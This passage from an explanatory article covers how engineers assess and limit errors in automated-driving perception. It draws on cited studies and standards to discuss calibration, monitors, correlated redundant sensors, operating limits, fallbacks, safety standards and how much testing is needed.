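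The limit is cautious, since many false braking events do not lead to a collision. But it covers only false braking, so a system that never braked would pass. Engineers need a separate limit for missed obstacles.

### Confidence scores and unfamiliar objects

A planner can use a detector's confidence score to choose a proportionate response, such as slowing down for a possible pedestrian. This works only if the scores are well calibrated, and long training can make them too high. Calibration does not help with an object the detector misses completely, because the planner receives no box or score for it.

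Scores can also be high for objects the model has never seen. Fraunhofer IKS's *Playing it safe with machine learning* gives the example of a classifier that knows only cats and dogs and receives a picture of an elephant. The classifier's final step, the softmax function, has to divide 100% between the two classes, and it does so using only the difference between their raw outputs. If a real dog produces raw outputs of 10 for "dog" and 7 for "cat", the score for "dog" is 95%. If the elephant produces 4 and 1, the score is also 95%, although the network found much less evidence for either class.

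Adding a class for unknown objects is difficult because the network would have to learn what all of them look like. Fraunhofer IKS describes two alternatives. One compares the network's neuron activity with patterns seen in training. The other trains a second network to compress and rebuild familiar images, and treats a poorly rebuilt image as unfamiliar. Houben and colleagues also describe methods that train a model to give low scores to unusual images, but in 2021 they found little research that applied any of these methods to object detectors.

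False alarms limit what a car can do with such a warning. Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes but wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones. In a million scenes, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones but also flags 9,999 familiar ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is correct. A car that stopped at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind it. Slowing slightly, or saving the images for later training, would be more suitable.

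Other monitors check for failures in the recognition software itself. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes one called FAME, which checks an AI component against formal specifications while the vehicle is running and triggers a safe state if the component violates them. If the component would otherwise fail unnoticed in 1 case in 1,000, a monitor that catches 90% of these failures reduces the rate of unnoticed failures to 1 in 10,000.

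### Tracking across frames

Trackers are good at removing errors that last one frame but poor at removing errors that persist. Suppose a detector reports a false object in 1% of frames. If the errors are independent, the probability of three false reports in a row is one in a million, so a system that waits for three consecutive detections would almost never react to a false object. But a reflection that causes one false report will probably cause another. If each false report has an 80% chance of recurring in the next frame, the probability of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 1 in 156.

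When a sensor briefly misses an object, a tracker can keep the object's record through the gap. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) questions whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames has failed. Keeping records for longer helps the car track a pedestrian who is briefly hidden, but it also makes the car brake for people who have already left.

Werling and colleagues note that long trucks can be hard to track in some conditions. A collision with a truck may also cause different injuries than a collision with a car. Engineers could therefore underestimate the risk if they treated tracking errors and injury severity as unrelated.

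### Redundant sensors

A second sensor can catch what the first one misses. If two channels each miss 1 object in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same object with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a shared cause, such as fog, which affects both at once. The probability of a joint miss becomes

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000101,

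or about 1 in 10,000. The shared cause makes joint misses about a hundred times more common and accounts for over 99% of them. Halving all the other misses would therefore bring almost no benefit.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a general formula for two channels that each miss a share p of objects:

probability of a joint miss ≈ ρp + p²,

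where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the channels always fail together. A correlation of 0.1 gives the result above.

One experiment tested how independent real networks are by training pairs of simple classifiers on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for CIFAR-10. Training them on separate images reduced it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for CIFAR-10. Using a different design for the second network made almost no difference. If two channels each miss 1 object in 1,000 and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, the second channel would catch only about 40% of the objects the first one misses.

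These networks were much less accurate than those in vehicles, and each pair worked from the same kind of image. Cameras, lidar and radar measure different physical properties, so their errors may be less correlated. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing networks three-dimensional digits from several directions. This reduced the correlation more effectively than the other methods, but the errors were still far from independent. They also trained networks whose errors were uncorrelated on average, but each network became less accurate.

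Agreement between two confident networks is also weaker evidence than it seems. The correlation between their errors was close to 1 on the eighth of test images where they were most certain, and 0.23 to 0.45 on the eighth where they were least certain. Some of the confident shared errors may have been correct answers marked wrong because of bad test labels. But when the labels are right, two networks can be certain of the same wrong answer, and comparing them will not reveal the mistake.

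#### How many sensors have to agree?

The system also needs a rule for when the channels disagree. The following table assumes that each channel misses 1 real object in 1,000, reports a false object in 1 empty scene in 1,000, and makes its errors independently.

| The car brakes if an object is reported by | Missed objects | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| a single channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
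| either of two channels | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| both of two channels | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| at least two of three channels | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 330,000 |

With two channels, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A two-out-of-three vote reduces both. Werling and colleagues use this rule in an example with a camera, a lidar and a radar that miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. A sensor with no misses in 1,000 trials might still miss one in the next thousand, so they estimate each failure probability as

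(misses + 1)/(trials + 2).

This gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the errors are independent, the vote fails to detect about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

The saving depends on the channels failing independently, but Werling and colleagues warn that radar and lidar can both struggle to distinguish a stationary object from the background. They recommend using different kinds of sensor, training the channels on separate data, and measuring failures separately for each known shared cause.

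Causes other than weather can also affect several sensors at once. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), frozen frames and delays can corrupt the data before the system combines them. Calibration errors can shift the positions of objects while every sensor appears to work normally. Combining camera, lidar and radar data into one model of the surroundings does not make the sensors independent. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* instead proposes two complete channels, so that the car can continue with one if the other is temporarily unavailable.

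### Operating limits and fallback

Engineers can prevent many errors by keeping a machine out of the conditions that cause them. The conditions they design it for are called its operational design domain, which can include limits on weather, light, speed, roads and traffic.

Suppose 1% of objects appear in fog and the rest in clear weather, and each of two channels misses 1 object in 20 in fog and 1 in 2,000 in clear weather. Each channel then misses about 1 in 1,000 overall. Even if the channels' errors are independent within each kind of weather, both miss about 1 object in 40,000, and 99% of those joint misses occur in fog. If the car never drives in fog, both channels miss only 1 object in 4 million.

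BMW's system operates only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified specification for a system of this type, Werling and colleagues also exclude rain, construction sites and motorway exits. But narrower limits can make the safety target stricter. If the target is to do better than human drivers, and humans rarely have serious crashes in slow traffic, the system has to be very safe to meet it.

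When conditions move outside the limits, the car needs a fallback. Fraunhofer IKS's *What happens when AI fails to deliver?* describes two, depending on the level of automation. At Level 3, the car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. At Level 4, the car cannot rely on a driver, so it slows down and finds a safe place to stop. In the specification by Werling and colleagues, a Level 3 car whose driver does not respond stops in its lane.

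Slowing down gives a car more time to recognise what is ahead. Suppose a car recognises obstacles 30 metres away, takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s². It can stop in time from speeds up to 62 km/h. If rain halves the recognition distance, the maximum falls to 41 km/h, and if the wet road also reduces braking to 4 m/s², it falls to 33 km/h. Werling and colleagues warn that treating these two effects of rain as independent could underestimate the risk, because they occur together.

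Fallbacks can fail too. A driver who has stopped paying attention may take over too late, and a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind. Werling and colleagues describe a car that detects a steering failure and brakes to a stop. If a slippery road caused the failure, it also weakens the braking. The system must also recognise that it has left its operating limits. A robotaxi that fails to recognise a construction zone will not detect the need to stop or turn away. This failure is one possible cause of Waymo's closed-lane incidents.

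### What the safety standards require

Three international documents cover most of this work for road vehicles. ISO 26262 deals with faults in electronics and software. It calls for engineers to correct every error they identify, an approach that Werling and colleagues consider unsuitable for recognition. No current system can detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and always judge the distance to within a metre.

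ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design or its performance is not good enough. As Betschinske and colleagues summarise it, engineers have to:

1. Identify harmful behaviour, such as unnecessary braking, and set an acceptable level of residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safety measures.
2. Look for weaknesses in the design and for the conditions that trigger them.
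3. Improve the system or restrict its use if the risk is too high, then repeat the analysis.
4. Test both known dangerous scenarios and unknown ones, for example through long-term driving.
5. Monitor the system after release and check whether the estimate of residual risk was right.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), extends this approach to AI. It covers series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so it does not apply to a warehouse robot. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) outlines the specification's process. Engineers begin by building an argument for why the system will be safe and defining safety requirements for the AI system. They draw these requirements from sources including the functions the AI system must perform, the safety requirements already assigned to it,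 the range of inputs it must handle, safety analyses, and weaknesses discovered in operation. They then manage the data and develop the model. The specification covers machine learning in general, and ISO notes that it does not cover deep neural networks in detail.

A guideline from Japan's AIST gives more specific advice on data, using the example of a car that must recognise traffic lights in Tokyo, where it may snow only one or two days a year. If snow affects recognition, engineers may need to include more images of snow than its frequency would suggest. In a shop's sales forecast, over-representing rare cases could reduce average accuracy, so the right mix of data depends on the purpose.

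The third edition of the guideline, from 2023, sets three levels of requirements for both correctness and stability. Correctness concerns the training, validation and test data, while stability concerns all other inputs.

| Level | Correctness | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare a suitable test set and decide in advance how to handle errors | Record the methods used to prevent overfitting |
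| 2 | Set an accuracy threshold in advance and test on additional data | Test on slightly altered data |
| 3 | Test the whole system, especially in risky cases | Formally guarantee some stability outside the dataset |

The edition leaves the additional requirements for its highest safety levels to future work. AIST's *Technical Report on Machine Learning Quality Evaluation and Improvement* (2024) shows that the fourth edition keeps both properties and adds continuous monitoring during operation. Methods for measuring such properties are not yet sufficiently established, according to the report.

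#### Do they set an accuracy target?

None of these documents sets a general accuracy target for recognition. AIST leaves the threshold to the developer. Werling and colleagues explain that under ISO 21448, engineers should derive the performance of each component from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, but that the standard is vague about how to do this for Level 3 and above. ISO/PAS 8800 then starts from target error rates already set for the AI component.

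BMW's framework fills this gap by starting from the injury rates of human drivers. It requires

k × (injury rate of the system) < injury rate of human drivers,

where k is a safety factor greater than 1, and it applies this separately to light, severe and fatal injuries. In an illustrative example with 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours of human driving, a factor of 2 would allow the system fewer than 75. Engineers then divide this allowance among the possible hazards and work out how reliable recognition has to be for each.

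Developers present the result in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough under stated conditions. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS, an earlier method for machine-learning safety cases, for focusing on development and requiring manual work that may not scale to systems with many models. A safety case must also remain valid after release, when a regulator can still withdraw permission, as California did for Waymo's freeway driving.

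### Can testing cover rare events?

Testing cannot cover every rare event directly. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many images it would take to prove that recognition is safer than human driving. If p is the highest acceptable probability of a failure per trial, a test without any failures needs about

−ln(α)/p

trials, where α is the permitted chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system. For α = 5%, this is 3/p.

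German traffic in 2019 had about one death per 250 million kilometres, so showing that a car matches human drivers would take about 750 million kilometres without a fatal crash. Gottschalk and colleagues also required the car to be ten times safer and allowed recognition to cause at most half of the remaining risk. With one labelled image every 10 metres, even their most favourable estimate requires 1.5 trillion images, which would cost more than a trillion euros to label by hand.

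With two independent channels, the requirement drops to about 52 million images. If the channels' errors have a correlation of only 0.01, it rises to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as many images as testing the whole system directly, so redundancy does not reduce the testing needed unless engineers have other good reasons to expect independence.

Werling and colleagues divide the problem into smaller parts. Data from customers' cars show how often a dangerous situation occurs, and engineers recreate it on a test track, perhaps 1,000 times, to measure how each sensor performs. Simulations then combine the results. This requires far less driving, but it can miss a hazard that nobody thought to include, and Werling and colleagues acknowledge that no known method guarantees a complete list of hazards.

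Road testing is therefore still necessary. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce it and found that all had substantial gaps and none could replace it completely. They also quote a draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much real-world test driving as current Level 2 systems, where the driver still supervises. Using the Level 2 method to calculate the distance for higher levels would give an impractical result. Monitoring after release can reveal some of the remaining hazards, and BMW's framework lets engineers temporarily switch the system off on particular stretches of road.

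### Can safety measures excuse avoidable errors?

Engineers who accept that recognition will never be perfect might stop correcting errors that better data would remove, especially if they ignore every error that causes no harm. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* argues that sensing failures matter only if they could lead to a safety incident. This is a reasonable way to decide which failures are most urgent, but a detector that misses a distant overturned lorry may later miss a nearby one for the same reason.

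ISO 21448 partly answers this objection, because it requires engineers to consider improving the system before they accept its residual risk. How much they have to improve it depends on which principle they choose. If the system only has to be safer than human drivers, it can pass with errors that a few thousand extra images would correct. The standard also permits a principle that requires risk to be as low as reasonably possible. Engineers would then have to correct those errors even if the car was already safer than a human driver, unless the cost was unreasonable.

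Werling and colleagues also separate uncertainty that more data can reduce from randomness that it cannot. More data can give a more precise estimate of how often a sensor misses a pedestrian, but it will not make a pedestrian less likely to step into the road. Their analysis identifies which uncertainties contribute most to the overall risk, so engineers can decide whether to collect more data or change the system.
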